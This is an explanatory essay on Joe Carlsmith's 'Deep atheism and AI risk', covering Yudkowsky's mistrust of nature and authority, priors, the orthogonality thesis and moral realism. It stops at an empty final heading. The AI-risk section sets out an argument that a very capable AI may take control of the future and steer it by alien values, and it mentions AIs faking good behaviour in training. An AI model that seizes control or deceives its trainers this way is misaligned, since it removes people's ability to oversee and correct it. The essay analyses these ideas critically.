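# Joe Carlsmith's "Deep atheism and AI risk" and its diagnosis of Eliezer Yudkowsky

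## What does "deep atheism" mean?

Deep atheism is a fundamental mistrust of nature and of intelligence as such. A deep atheist believes that there is no benevolent God, and that neither nature nor intelligence by itself ensures that things go well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith named this attitude in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), an essay on the roots of the fear that advanced AI will slip out of human control and destroy or disempower humanity. He suggests that one very influential version of this fear, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made famous, comes from a much more general distrust of the world.

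Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. When he wrote the essay, he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he wrote reports on whether AI systems might seek power and whether they might fake good behaviour during training. In November 2025 he announced that he was moving to the AI company Anthropic. According to *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile by the research group Forethought, he works there on the constitution for Anthropic's AI model, Claude, which sets out how Claude should act and why. In the last essay of the series, Carlsmith calls himself "quite sympathetic" to deep atheism's basic view of what deserves trust.

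Yudkowsky has written about AI and human rationality for more than two decades. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularise the worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from the ones people would want it to have. His essays also shaped the rationalists, a loose community that studies how to reason better, many of them on the forum LessWrong. In his introduction to *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith treats Yudkowsky as a "paradigmatic deep atheist" and links that outlook to Yudkowsky's concern about AI.

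*Deep atheism and AI risk*, published on 4 January 2024, is the second of ten essays in Joe Carlsmith's series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.) The series is about how agents with different values should treat one another, and when it is right to seek power or to share it. The first essay is about gentleness towards animals, aliens and AI systems, and how that gentleness can get a person killed. Much of the series after the second essay is about the opposite danger, that people who trust nothing outside their own control have a reason to want ever more of it. In a lecture at Stanford University on 1 October 2024, Carlsmith described the series as less a linear argument than a "meditation", and readers have to piece together a precise theory of deep atheism from images, asides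 and a few later clarifications.

### The man who trusted bears

Carlsmith takes his central image from Werner Herzog's film *Grizzly Man*, about Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in a national park in Alaska. Treadwell filmed the bears up close for hundreds of hours, petted them and talked to them. He refused to carry bear mace or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Carlsmith describes the film in the first essay, *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, and recalls it at the start of the second.

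Herzog thinks Treadwell misunderstood the bears. One of the men who cleaned up the site says in the film that Treadwell acted as if he were working with "people wearing bear costumes". Herzog looks for kinship or mercy in the bears' faces and finds "only the overwhelming indifference of nature", along with a "half-bored interest in food".

Carlsmith accepts only part of this. He thinks Treadwell was right to look for a fellow creature in the bear, because a bear is one, and he faults Herzog for making the animals so blank and machine-like. But he keeps the lesson about expectations, which is that Treadwell's love for the bears, though real, was no evidence of what a hungry bear would do. A person can believe that a bear has an inner life, care about it a great deal, and still carry mace in case it attacks.

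In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith extends the lesson from bears to Nature. He uses "Nature" and "the Real" in much the same way, to mean reality as a whole, which people did not make and do not control. He sees an orientation like Herzog's in the rationalist discussion of AI, and says it also applies to "bare intelligence", the ability to understand and steer the world, considered apart from any particular values.

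### Shallow and deep

For Carlsmith, shallow atheism is disbelief in a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good. He regards this as the easy part. Deep atheism "finds not-God in more places". The idea is that people can stop believing in God and still trust something larger to make things come out right. Carlsmith finds Yudkowsky rejecting several such substitutes, including some that a rationalist would be likely to trust: science as a tradition, the physicist Richard Feynman as a teacher, Bayesianism (the theory that a rational person holds beliefs in degrees and revises them by the rules of probability), and the rationalist community itself.

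A deep atheist sees science as a human institution and trusts it as much as its record in a given field supports. Someone who leaves a church might instead let science settle what to believe, and assume without checking that the scientific community must be handling the important questions well. That person is an atheist in the ordinary sense, but not a deep atheist, because they now trust science as they once trusted the church, the way a child trusts a parent.

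Some people place a similar trust in markets and evolution, believing that good outcomes emerge if everyone competes and nobody steers. In the Stanford lecture, Carlsmith answered that the most powerful competitor wins, and power is not the same as goodness. Competitors improve their chances of winning whenever they trade something good for more power, so in the long run competition selects for power at the expense of everything else. He added that he had not included this mistrust of competition in the notion of deep atheism, and that perhaps he should.

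Deep atheists also doubt that reason will lead every sufficiently intelligent being to work out what is right and act on it, though other atheists may still expect this. Carlsmith's counterexample is a chess engine, which will keep playing chess and never decide to help the meek, however much its makers improve it.

His most explicit definition, also from that lecture, gives deep atheism two main components. The first is naturalism, by which Carlsmith chiefly means denying that a perfect being underlies everything and makes reality and goodness the same at bottom. The second is moral anti-realism, roughly the view that no moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes. The part of it that matters to him is a more specific claim, that intelligent agents do not converge on the same values as they get smarter. Naturalism removes the ground for trusting nature, and non-convergence removes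 the ground for trusting intelligence. He says the two combine "along with various other vibes", so the definition is a loose one.

Carlsmith uses the terms "yin" and "yang" to describe what depends on trust. By yin he means receiving, resting and letting go, and by yang he means acting and controlling. The terms come from Chinese cosmology, but Carlsmith calls his usage "somewhat stipulative" and sets aside the traditional associations with temperature and with light and dark. Worship is yin, and so is sleeping in a parent's arms. Letting go makes sense when whatever takes over will treat you well, which is why yin goes with trust, and why a wholly good God would justify so much of both. Without that trust, there is pressure towards yang, because if nothing else will bring about the good outcome, someone has to do it.

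The deep atheist lets go completely only when forming beliefs, which calls for scout mindset, the motivation to see things as they are and not as one wishes they were. Carlsmith describes this as a wholehearted yin, since the scout takes in the evidence without trying to influence the conclusion. Scout mindset also rules out trusting before looking, so a scout cannot dismiss a hypothesis because it would be too horrible, or hold on to a comforting one by faith.

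Scout mindset alone does not make someone a deep atheist, though. As Carlsmith points out, scouts can trust parents, institutions or natural processes if the evidence is good enough, and a scout could in principle examine the world and conclude that it is safe. Deep atheists have also examined the world, but have low expectations of it.

### Hostile, indifferent or unreliable

Mistrust of nature can mean several things, and the discussion often shifts between them. Someone might think that reality is hostile, in that something in it works against us. They might think it is indifferent, in that nothing in it aims at our good or our harm. Or they might think only that it is unreliable, in that nobody can count on it to turn out well, whatever its underlying nature.

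Herzog sees "overwhelming indifference" in the bears, but in the same film he says that the common denominator of the universe is "chaos, hostility, and murder". These are different claims, because a murderer is not indifferent to the victim. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen includes both in *Notes on deep atheism* (2025), where he describes deep atheism as the view that reality is "fundamentally hostile or indifferent to human flourishing".

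Carlsmith's deep atheist believes in the indifference and the unreliability and has no need of the hostility. One of the passages that Carlsmith quotes from Yudkowsky contains the sentence "I do not believe the universe to be evil", and it comes from an essay written in grief, where the opposite would have been easy to say. In the lecture Carlsmith gave a simple model. Imagine every possible arrangement of the matter in a room, and sort the arrangements into good, bad and neutral. A few contain happy people and a few contain people in pain. The vast majority are just stuff. An unguided process, on this picture, will most likely land somewhere in the neutral heap. (That can be bad enough if the stuff used to be you.)

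The claims are also logically independent. An indifferent process may dependably give people something they want, as the sun does for farmers by coming up every morning. To conclude that nature is unreliable because it is indifferent, one must also assume that good things are rare and particular arrangements, which seldom come about unless someone arranges them. Carlsmith calls this "a hazy intuition" and says that it is far from an airtight argument. Reality could also be unreliable without being indifferent, for instance if a moody god ran it.

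### Is it atheism, and can anyone mistrust nature?

Nielsen reports that when he mentions deep atheism, people often object to the name because the subject is the character of the universe, not the existence of God. A fervent believer might think that God is cruel or chaotic. Another might think that God is loving but the universe is hostile, and that God is the only way out. Nielsen's real example is the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who asked in his diary after his wife died of cancer what reason he had to think God good. Nielsen counts Lewis as having been, for a while, a deep atheist who believed deeply in God. Albert Einstein was the opposite, an atheist or close to it who had extraordinary faith that the universe is orderly and knowable. Nielsen, who calls himself an "optimistic cosmist", offers "cosmic pessimist" as an alternative term. He admits that it has problems too, and he expects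 that "deep atheism" will not catch on.

This seems right as a point about ordinary English, but it is a weaker objection to the concept. Carlsmith defines shallow atheism as disbelief in a God who is both all-powerful and wholly good, so a believer in a cruel God already counts as a shallow atheist. A believer who expects a loving God to rescue people from a hostile universe is not a deep atheist, because that person distrusts the created world but trusts what lies beneath it, and thinks that all will be well in the end.

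Carlsmith later conceded part of the point. The closing essay, *Loving a world you don't trust*, defends an ethic he calls humanism, which he describes as a specific form of deep atheism. Yet he is unsure whether humanism requires that there be no God. His examples include the heroes of Philip Pullman's *His Dark Materials* and Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America*, who defy some sort of God that exists in their worlds. Humanism, he writes, is more about how you "look back" at reality than about what you see there. This is hard to reconcile with the Stanford definition, which makes naturalism one of the two components of deep atheism. Reading naturalism as the denial of only a perfect God would resolve the conflict, but that is a reader's interpretation rather than Carlsmith's own.

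Nielsen also complains that Carlsmith never defines the term precisely and develops it through examples instead. That is true of the January essay, where Carlsmith says only that he is trying to "point at" the orientation. The lecture comes closer to defining it but leaves the boundary open in at least two places, the status of a less than perfect God and the mistrust of competition. We can therefore say whether someone is a deep atheist in clear cases, but it would be a mistake to insist on an answer in the others.

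Another objection, from a commenter on LessWrong, is that trust and distrust are social emotions, so feeling either towards nature means treating it as a person. On this view, deep atheism is closer to theism than shallow atheism is, because it still treats nature as a parent and only changes the feelings about that parent from warm to cold. A thorough atheism would not personify nature at all.

Trusting nature need not mean what trusting a friend means. In the closing essay, Carlsmith glosses trustworthy as "can be counted on to end up good", or as something one can safely give up control to. People often make that kind of judgement about things without minds. A skater who distrusts the ice on a lake expects it to break, but she doesn't suspect it of bad faith. Mistrust of nature in this sense is a prediction, and it doesn't require treating nature as a person.

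The reply successfully defends the claim, but the commenter still has a point about the mood. Carlsmith describes nature as a "terrible Mother" who eats her babies and the deep atheist as an orphan, but people don't feel orphaned by a sheet of ice. Nielsen thinks these stances towards the universe mostly form below the level of argument, through events such as the death of a child, and he reads the essay as mainly about that level. An emotional posture tends to accompany the forecast, but whether the forecast is right doesn't depend on what one thinks of the posture.

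The essay did well on LessWrong, where the moderators curated it, meaning they selected it for wider reading. A reviewer who returned to it after two years found it surprisingly long and liked the treatment of moral realism least. The reviewer had forgotten almost all the details but still remembered the label. This is only one reader, on a site full of people who already knew Yudkowsky's work, so it does little to refute Nielsen's guess about the wider world. Carlsmith's 2024 writing as a whole was popular on the forum. In *Voting results for the 2024 review*, he took first place and six of the top fifty places, out of 4,826 posts.

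## Why, on Carlsmith's reading, does Yudkowsky trust neither nature nor human authority?

Carlsmith bases his portrait of Yudkowsky on Yudkowsky's own essays and stories, which mix autobiography with a good deal of evolutionary biology. They make it easy to understand how someone could come to feel that nobody is in charge. Much of Carlsmith's essay is about the difference between understanding that feeling and having a reason to think it is correct.

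### God, parents and Science

Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family. In *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008) he recalls the last time he asked God for something, on behalf of the boy next door. He has forgotten what he asked for, though it may have been that things would turn out all right for the boy, or that the boy would become Jewish. He remembers having a higher authority to appeal to when something was beyond him, and taking this so much for granted that it didn't feel comforting.

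When Yudkowsky lost his faith in God, he also lost confidence in the people who had taught him to believe. In *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* (2008), he writes that growing up in a religious family "broke my core emotional trust in the sanity of the people around me", and that nobody starts growing as a rationalist until that trust breaks.

Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky views this as a formative trauma, which seems a little strong. Yudkowsky calls his own upbringing tame next to those of friends who had to break out of a cult or see past a parent's madness, and most of his essay is about losing his trust in Science. At eighteen, he admitted that scientists were slow and played favourites, but he never doubted the ideal that experiment decides which hypothesis wins. At twenty-three, he realised that a theory of his had been stupid, and that the rules of science would have let him waste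 ten years testing it, so long as he admitted afterwards that it was wrong. He warns his readers, "You are not safe. Ever," but he reports no great emotional upheaval, only that it became obvious to him that he had been a fool while following the rules.

The same theme runs through Yudkowsky's fiction. Carlsmith quotes his version of Harry Potter, who had loving parents but never felt he could trust their decisions, because "they weren't sane enough". Harry thinks people become heroes because they have nobody else to leave the final responsibility to. Carlsmith also quotes Yudkowsky's verse about a rescuer who has no rescuer, "no mother and no father, only nothingness above", and reads it as a call to yang.

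Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda died at nineteen. In an essay about the death, which Carlsmith quotes at length, Yudkowsky says that when he heard the news on the phone "there was never a moment of disbelief", because he knew what kind of universe he lived in. His religious relatives had to understand how a benevolent God could have done this. Yudkowsky did not have to explain this, but he also had no God to be angry with, so his anger became a desire to remake a world that permits such deaths. He had been angry about death before Yehuda died. At seventeen, he wrote that he had "had it" with a world in which 150,000 people die every day, and that none of it was necessary.

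Carlsmith counts these passages among Yudkowsky's most powerful, and thinks they also help explain why Yudkowsky mistrusts human authority. Many rationalists want far more research on ageing, and some sign up for cryonics, having their bodies frozen after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Most of society shows little interest in either. Someone who sees death as Yudkowsky does will think that parents, teachers and governments are standing by while people die, and making excuses for it.

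### A world where nothing is forbidden

Yudkowsky makes his most careful case against trusting nature in *Beyond the Reach of God*, with a thought experiment he invented "to smash my own optimism". He had long since stopped believing in God, but he had noticed that part of him still believed everything would be all right in the end.

As a child, Yudkowsky believed in a God who would not bring him a lemonade from the refrigerator but would surely step in before things got too bad. He imagines someone trying to escape this God by simulating a world on a computer, using Conway's Game of Life. The Game is a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. It can carry out any computation, so in principle it could contain conscious beings, and a cruel programmer could torture them. God could still intervene by altering the computer's transistors.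 But if nobody runs the program, and someone only asks what would follow mathematically from a certain starting grid and those rules, not even God can change the answer. The rules contain nothing about fairness. In the world they describe, someone like Genghis Khan can murder a million people and die happy. People fall ill because viruses happened to evolve, and the illness teaches them nothing. Yudkowsky suggests that our own world is like this.

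Yudkowsky is writing less for believers than for atheists who still feel that some outcomes are not allowed, as he once felt about human extinction. His examples of what they trust include democracy, technology and "positive-sum games" (dealings in which everyone can gain). He calls such a thing sacred to a person who cannot imagine it leading to anything really bad without some compensating good.

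The thought experiment shows only that no law of physics rules out a catastrophe for being too unfair or senseless. It doesn't show how likely any particular catastrophe is, so someone could accept every step of the argument and still expect a long and pleasant future.

### The beetles that ate their young

Yudkowsky also has evidence about how nature behaves in practice, and his most memorable example has turned out to be partly wrong. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) he describes biologists who believed, before 1966, that predators hold back from breeding so as not to exhaust their prey. The trouble with this idea is that a fox that has fewer cubs leaves more rabbits for every other fox, including the foxes that breed as fast as they can. A gene for restraint can spread only if the benefits go mainly to other animals that carry it. Yudkowsky states the condition as

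C / B < F_ST

where C is what restraint costs the animal, B is what its neighbours gain, and F_ST measures how closely related neighbours are on average. He cites a simulation in which altruism costs 3% of an animal's fitness, groups made up only of altruists are twice as fit as selfish groups, and each group has 25 members. Altruists and selfish animals then coexist. If the groups grow to 50 members, or the cost rises to 6%, the altruists die out. Real foxes are unlikely to meet such demanding conditions.

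The biologist Michael Wade created the conditions artificially. He kept flour beetles in separate groups and repeatedly selected some groups for having many adults and others for having few. According to the summary in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (2014), after nine rounds the groups selected for many adults averaged 178 beetles and those selected for few averaged 20.

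In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky explains that the small groups stayed small because the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae". He calls this massively obvious in retrospect. The earlier biologists had started from a beautiful picture of nature in harmony and then looked for a mechanism that would produce it, so they never thought of the ugly ways evolution might keep numbers down.

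Carlsmith looked up the paper Yudkowsky cites and could not find this result. In the paper's table, adults in the groups selected for small size ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than adults in the control groups, which Wade had not selected for size. The rates were about the same in the groups selected for small size and those selected for large size. Carlsmith also found nothing about female larvae and wondered whether Yudkowsky had meant a different paper.

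A commenter on LessWrong replied with a passage from the body of Wade's paper. The table averages all the small-size populations together, which hides large differences among them. Wade found the pooled result unexpected, because these populations had far fewer adults than the controls even though they did at least as well on the traits he measured. When he compared the populations individually, he found significant differences on five of the nine traits. Some had more cannibalism than the controls, while others took longer to develop or produced fewer eggs. Wade concluded that a population can stay small in many ways.

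This means that Carlsmith read the table correctly, and that Yudkowsky was right that selection for small groups can produce cannibals. But the passage that supports Yudkowsky on cannibalism counts against him on restraint. He wrote that such selection "would not select for individuals who restrained their own breeding", and some of Wade's populations did breed less. (Lower fecundity need not be an evolved habit of restraint, since the beetles may simply have become less fertile. It is still closer to what the earlier biologists expected than anything in Yudkowsky's account.)

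Nobody in the exchange found support for the detail about female larvae. The commenter pointed out that if adults had singled out females, the sex ratio should have varied between populations, and Wade's table does not seem to show that. Yudkowsky may have misread the table, or assumed that eating females would be the most efficient way to limit growth. If he assumed it, he made a version of the mistake he was warning about, since people can be tempted to believe a grim picture of nature just as they can a pretty one.

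The error does little to weaken Carlsmith's diagnosis, because he uses the beetles to show how Yudkowsky sees nature, and a mistaken example can show that just as well. The general point about nature's cruelty doesn't depend on the beetles either, since Carlsmith repeats two of Yudkowsky's other examples, the wasps whose larvae eat their way out of living caterpillars and the old elephants that starve when their last set of teeth falls out.

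Yudkowsky returned to the theme in his story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), in which humans meet an insect-like species that eats its own conscious, suffering children. The aliens' word for "good" translates as "to eat children", and they kept the practice even after gaining the power to change themselves. Unlike beetles, which have no idea what they are doing, the aliens have thought carefully about the practice and approve of it, so waiting for them to become more reflective would not help.

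### Facing bad news and expecting it

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky's mistrust has two sources, which are easy to confuse. One is openness to bad news, which is part of scout mindset and which any honest inquiry requires. A Bayesian gives at least a little probability to every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, however horrible. Even a believer who is 99% sure that God is good has to leave a tiny probability that God is evil.

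The other source of this distrust is a factual judgement that a given parent, institution or natural process does not deserve much trust. Openness to bad news does not lead to this judgement by itself, since an open-minded person may also find the world safe. Yudkowsky found death, disease and a good deal of incompetence. Carlsmith agrees with much of this, but points out that it is an empirical finding and that other honest people may weigh the evidence differently.

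Carlsmith charges that Yudkowsky mixes the two together, and often treats people who disagree with him about the facts as if they were failing to face them. If the charge is right, it matters a great deal for how one argues with Yudkowsky. For example, the claim that drug regulators do a decent job can be checked, but Yudkowsky could dismiss it without checking if he took it as a sign that the person making it still needs a parent.

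Yudkowsky's own texts give the charge some support. In *Beyond the Reach of God* he asks whether the Second World War would have happened if Hitler's parents had conceived a different child. He thinks it probably would not have, and says the main reason to doubt this would be a refusal to accept that the universe could make so little sense. But a historian might doubt it for ordinary reasons, such as the terms of the peace in 1919 or the effects of the Depression on German politics. Yudkowsky may still be right about Hitler, but he explains the disagreement psychologically before dealing with the evidence on the other side.

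The claim that rationalists must first lose their trust in the people around them has a similar weakness. Yudkowsky bases it on friends who happened to volunteer stories about their childhoods, and he admits that he has trouble saying why it should be true. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that broken trust makes people more variable. Some become more rational, while others fall deeper into delusion. If Hanson is right, Yudkowsky noticed the successes because they were the people he knew. (Yudkowsky adds in a postscript that he found a "fairly inexcusable flaw" in the essay's reasoning and left it in, so that nobody would feel safe in taking his advice.)

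Some evidence also favors Yudkowsky. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, he writes that people who cannot picture even one lawful universe in which the dreadful thing happens are not yet "ready to argue probabilities". Here he separates whether something could happen from how likely it is, and he sensibly puts the first question first, since nobody can estimate the chance of something they refuse to imagine. He knows the distinction, so the fairest version of Carlsmith's charge is that he doesn't apply it consistently.

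### Why a stranger to God might expect little

Carlsmith also offers an explanation of Yudkowsky's outlook that depends less on his life story. He suggests that Yudkowsky's deep atheism comes from combining disbelief in God with scout mindset and a rough view about which hypotheses deserve a low prior, meaning a low probability before considering the evidence at hand.

Without a perfect God beneath everything, the fact that something exists is no reason to think it good. Reality could still be good, but that is one specific hypothesis among many. Rationalists call taking such a hypothesis seriously without enough evidence "privileging the hypothesis". In the standard example, a detective investigating a murder in a city of a million people makes this mistake by starting with whether Mortimer Snodgrass did it, when nothing points to him. Similarly, someone who knows only that a thing exists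 should not assume that it is good or bad, since most arrangements of matter, as in Carlsmith's model of the room, are neither.

An illustrative calculation shows how the argument works and what its limits are. Suppose the prior for a hypothesis is one in a million, so the odds in its favor are 1 to 999,999. Under Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose this ratio is 1,000 for every piece.

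| Pieces of evidence | Odds for the hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999,999 | 0.0001% |
| One | 1,000 to 999,999 | about 0.1% |
| Two | 1,000,000 to 999,999 | about 50% |
| Three | 1,000,000,000 to 999,999 | about 99.9% |

Because its prior is so low, the hypothesis is still almost certainly false after one piece of very strong evidence, but two more pieces make it almost certainly true. Carlsmith gives his own name as an example. Most people are not called Joe, but once he tells you that he is, you know. Anyone who has lived in the world for a while has a lot of evidence about it and should soon stop relying on priors.

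But the evidence has to be independent and depend on the truth. Three witnesses who all read the same newspaper count as roughly one. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky often also assumes that people usually arrive at hopeful beliefs by wishful thinking. If someone would say that all is well whether or not it is, their saying so has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and provides almost no evidence. That would explain why so much reassurance leaves Yudkowsky unmoved. But how often hopeful people are fooling themselves is also an empirical question.

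One gap in the argument is that "Mortimer didn't do it" is also a hypothesis, and it is almost certainly true. The rule can therefore apply only to hypotheses in which things are a "particular" way. Carlsmith concedes that "particular" may just mean "improbable", in which case the argument would assume its conclusion.

The result also depends on one's ethics. Shaking a box of sand will almost certainly not produce a sandcastle, so someone who thinks only sandcastles are good should expect to be disappointed, while someone who thinks anything else is good should expect to be pleased. People who think what matters most is that nobody suffers are in the second position, because sand doesn't suffer and a random arrangement of matter is therefore probably fine. Carlsmith remarks that this makes suffering-focused ethics the optimistic view, at least until its adherents look at what happens to animals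 in the wild. Yudkowsky counts far fewer outcomes as good, so his priors are more pessimistic.

The argument from priors is also limited because, as Carlsmith notes in a footnote, the hypotheses people actually encounter have often been through some kind of selection already. The same is largely true of parents and institutions. Evolution has shaped parents to care for their children, and people set up drug regulators to keep dangerous drugs off the market. Parents and regulators may still do these jobs badly, but nobody should start from odds of a million to one against them. The argument therefore counts mainly against trusting nature as a whole. To justify distrusting a particular parent or government agency, Yudkowsky needs evidence of how that parent or agency has performed.

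### When is vigilance worth the trouble?

Even if the evidence shows that an authority makes mistakes, checking everything it says may not be worth the effort. Following Kaj Sotala, another writer on LessWrong, Carlsmith notes that vigilance uses up resources and that the mere possibility of danger does not justify it. He finds the constant watchfulness of Yudkowsky's characters "grinding and relentless and tiring". It may come easily to Yudkowsky himself, but Carlsmith expects him to be a special case.

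Yudkowsky does not seem to have published a full reply to Carlsmith's diagnosis, but he had granted part of this point long before. In *Beyond the Reach of God* he says that not every rationalist should meditate on nature's neutrality. People who mainly want to be happy can wear a seatbelt, buy health insurance and think about something else. He reserves these unpleasant thoughts for people who plan to take on a problem where a single failure is fatal and nobody has adjusted the difficulty to their abilities. This is a reasonable answer about the burden of vigilance, and it makes vigilance a duty for a few people instead of a condition for thinking well. But it is hard to reconcile with his claim earlier that year that nobody grows as a rationalist until their trust breaks.

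Yudkowsky's answer doesn't address whether the vigilant person would do any better. An airline passenger may be right that pilots sometimes make fatal errors, but would still be mad to take over the controls. Likewise, a child who is more fallible than its parents is rational to keep relying on them. Carlsmith observes that one way to have nothing above you is to put everyone else below you, and he suspects that Yudkowsky's sense of having no parents comes partly from doing this.

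In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, one reader asked why people should think for themselves if they know of someone more trustworthy. Another replied that people who cannot trust their own judgement cannot trust their choice of guide either. The first reader pointed out that choosing a good guide is often much easier than doing the guide's job. Patients, for example, can compare surgeons' results without being able to operate. So how far people should trust an institution over themselves depends on the track record of each. Carlsmith finds Yudkowsky less convincing on this question than on death.

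## How does mistrust of intelligence lead to fear of AI?

Yudkowsky expects that a smart enough machine could master the physical world more completely than any human planner has. Carlsmith grants this and traces Yudkowsky's mistrust to the values the machine might have. Intelligence lets an agent steer, but where it steers depends on its "heart", Carlsmith's word for basic values. If those values are bad, more intelligence makes the result worse.

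Carlsmith doesn't set the argument out as a list, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Intelligence finds means to an agent's ends but supplies no basic values.
2. Human values came from our particular history.
3. An AI's values will come from a different process.
4. A very capable AI will gain control of the future and steer it by its own values.
5. So unless AI reliably inherits human values, the future will lose almost all its worth.

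Carlsmith traces the philosophical claim that intelligence supplies no basic values to David Hume, who called reason a slave of the passions. Thinking can teach an agent new facts, expose contradictions in its principles and show it how its own mind works. It can even lead the agent to give up a value, but only for the sake of another value it already had. Nick Bostrom called the resulting view the "orthogonality thesis": almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI far smarter than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

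The argument makes empirical claims about where human values came from, where an AI's values will come from and how much power the AI will have. Its conclusion is partly a judgement about what makes a future worth having, and it follows only if values close to human ones would not be good enough.

The orthogonality thesis is the modest claim that a brilliant AI could have terrible goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people of defending this claim and then carrying on as if they had shown that such an AI probably will have terrible goals. This is a fair complaint, because the thesis doesn't establish how likely that outcome is. To estimate the likelihood, one has to look at how people build AI.

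### Would a smarter AI find out what is good?

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page on a website about AI alignment, describes what would make the thesis false. If aliens offered a superintelligence a fortune to make paperclips, it would presumably do the job brilliantly. But suppose a mind could want paperclips for their own sake only if it had a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless they are and also made it less intelligent. Then no paperclip maximiser could be as capable as the mind the aliens hired, and intelligence and goals would not be independent.

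Some moral realists believe something like this. Carlsmith focuses on those who place moral truth outside the natural world, and he distinguishes three views of how that truth could affect a mind.

Moral truth might exist but have no effect on the natural world. Our moral intuitions would then come entirely from evolution and upbringing, and we would have no reason to think they match the truth. Carlsmith calls this view hopeless as an account of moral knowledge, since it gives people no better access to moral truth than paperclip maximisers have. It also gives us no basis for predictions about AI, because a smarter machine would be guessing just as we are.

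Alternatively, a sufficiently intelligent agent might both discover moral truth and act on it. On this view, aliens and AIs should agree with us about morality once everyone is smart enough, just as we expect them to agree about arithmetic. A paperclip maximiser would eventually ask what it ought to do, given that it wants to make paperclips, work out that it ought to do something else, and do that instead. Its makers could then skip the moral training and just make it smarter.

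Carlsmith says that few realists go this far, but *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, another forum post, comes close. It describes a man who would prefer great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. If he became fully rational, he would surely see that the day makes no difference. The post argues that a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its goals. It also quotes Bostrom's objection that strong enough standing desires could motivate an agent to do anything, however intelligent it is.

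The Tuesday example helps the realist less than it seems to, because the man already cares about his pain on the other six days and reason only has to extend that concern. A paperclip maximiser has no concern for pleasure to extend, so reason would have to create one, which Hume denied it could do. Even if every mind eventually becomes good, an AI might be able to take control of the world well before its moral reasoning gets that far.

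The remaining possibility is that reason finds moral truth but need not obey it. People often conclude that they should give more to charity and then keep the money. An AI might likewise know what is good and not care. Carlsmith compares such an AI to the demons of Christian tradition, who rebelled against a God they knew. He later made a similar distinction in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, where he expects advanced AIs to become capable of philosophy more or less by default and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it well.

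We could expect a smarter AI to become good on its own only if reasoning led it both to discover moral truth and to act on it. A moral realist who thinks that AIs will need good motives as well as good arguments therefore has the same practical problem as Yudkowsky, which is how to give AIs those motives.

### Prime numbers and pebbles

The LessWrong reviewer who criticized Carlsmith's treatment of realism thought Carlsmith had argued against a weak form of it. The reviewer prefers to give moral claims a status like that of mathematical ones, arguing that nobody worries that the real numbers exist in an inaccessible realm outside nature. Whether aliens would use them is an empirical question about which ideas different minds tend to reach. The reviewer would be surprised if any advanced reasoner lacked something like the natural numbers, and expects most to develop a number line, though perhaps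 not our version of set theory. Different minds might also converge on some parts of morality.

This version of moral realism is better than the one that puts moral truth out of reach, because it explains how anyone could know anything about morality. But the reviewer says it would not solve AI risk, and one of Yudkowsky's stories shows why.

*Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles. The Pebblesorters can't say what makes a heap correct, but the reader soon notices that the correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. An ancient leader built a heap of 91, and later generations scattered it (91 is 7 times 13). A nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 19 next to a heap of 103 (19 times 103 is 1,957). As their civilisation has grown wiser, the Pebblesorters have agreed about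 larger and larger heaps. They conclude that a superintelligent AI would certainly make correct ones, so they throw algorithms together at random until something intelligent comes out.

The Pebblesorters are right that a superintelligence could recognise a prime number at a glance, but they have no reason to think that it would care. One commenter on the story asked readers, who can all see that 8 is not prime, whether they planned to devote their lives to sorting pebbles. Another argued instead that if the Pebblesorters asked their AI for "correct" heaps, it would work out that they meant primes and would never build a heap of 8. That's true of an AI that wants to do what they ask, but the Pebblesorters would first have to build one.

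In the LessWrong comments on Carlsmith's essay, readers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky is an anti-realist. One called him a moral fictionalist, someone who treats moral talk as a useful story. Another called him an anti-realist, then began to doubt it after rereading what he wrote about the Pebblesorters. Yudkowsky insists that they are trying to do what is prime, not what is "p-prime", and that humans are likewise trying to do what is right, not what is right-for-humans. On this reading, "right" refers to a fixed standard that is the same on every planet, roughly where human moral reflection would end up if it went on long enough. That sounds like realism, but the view also has an anti-realist side, because human evolution determined which standard our word refers to, and minds with another history have no reason to be moved by it.

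The reader who changed sides also noticed that Yudkowsky could have replaced "right" with another word and left almost everything else he wrote unchanged. So as far as AI is concerned, the dispute is mostly about wording. On either reading, a superintelligence would know what people mean by "right" and might not care about it.

The dispute affects how the diagnosis should be stated. *An even deeper atheism*, a later essay in the series, describes anti-realism as a core issue for Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, though one they name less often. Carlsmith's evidence is a passage in which Yudkowsky contrasts beliefs with goals. When an agent has a false belief, reality "hits back", because the agent's predictions fail. Nothing similar happens to an agent whose goals fit the situations it has met so far but lead somewhere terrible in new ones. This passage is about whether minds converge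 on the same goals, and someone could accept it whatever they think "right" means. Carlsmith also said in his Stanford lecture that non-convergence was the part that mattered to him, so the diagnosis should rest on that and leave out the anti-realism label.

### How wrong can an AI's values be?

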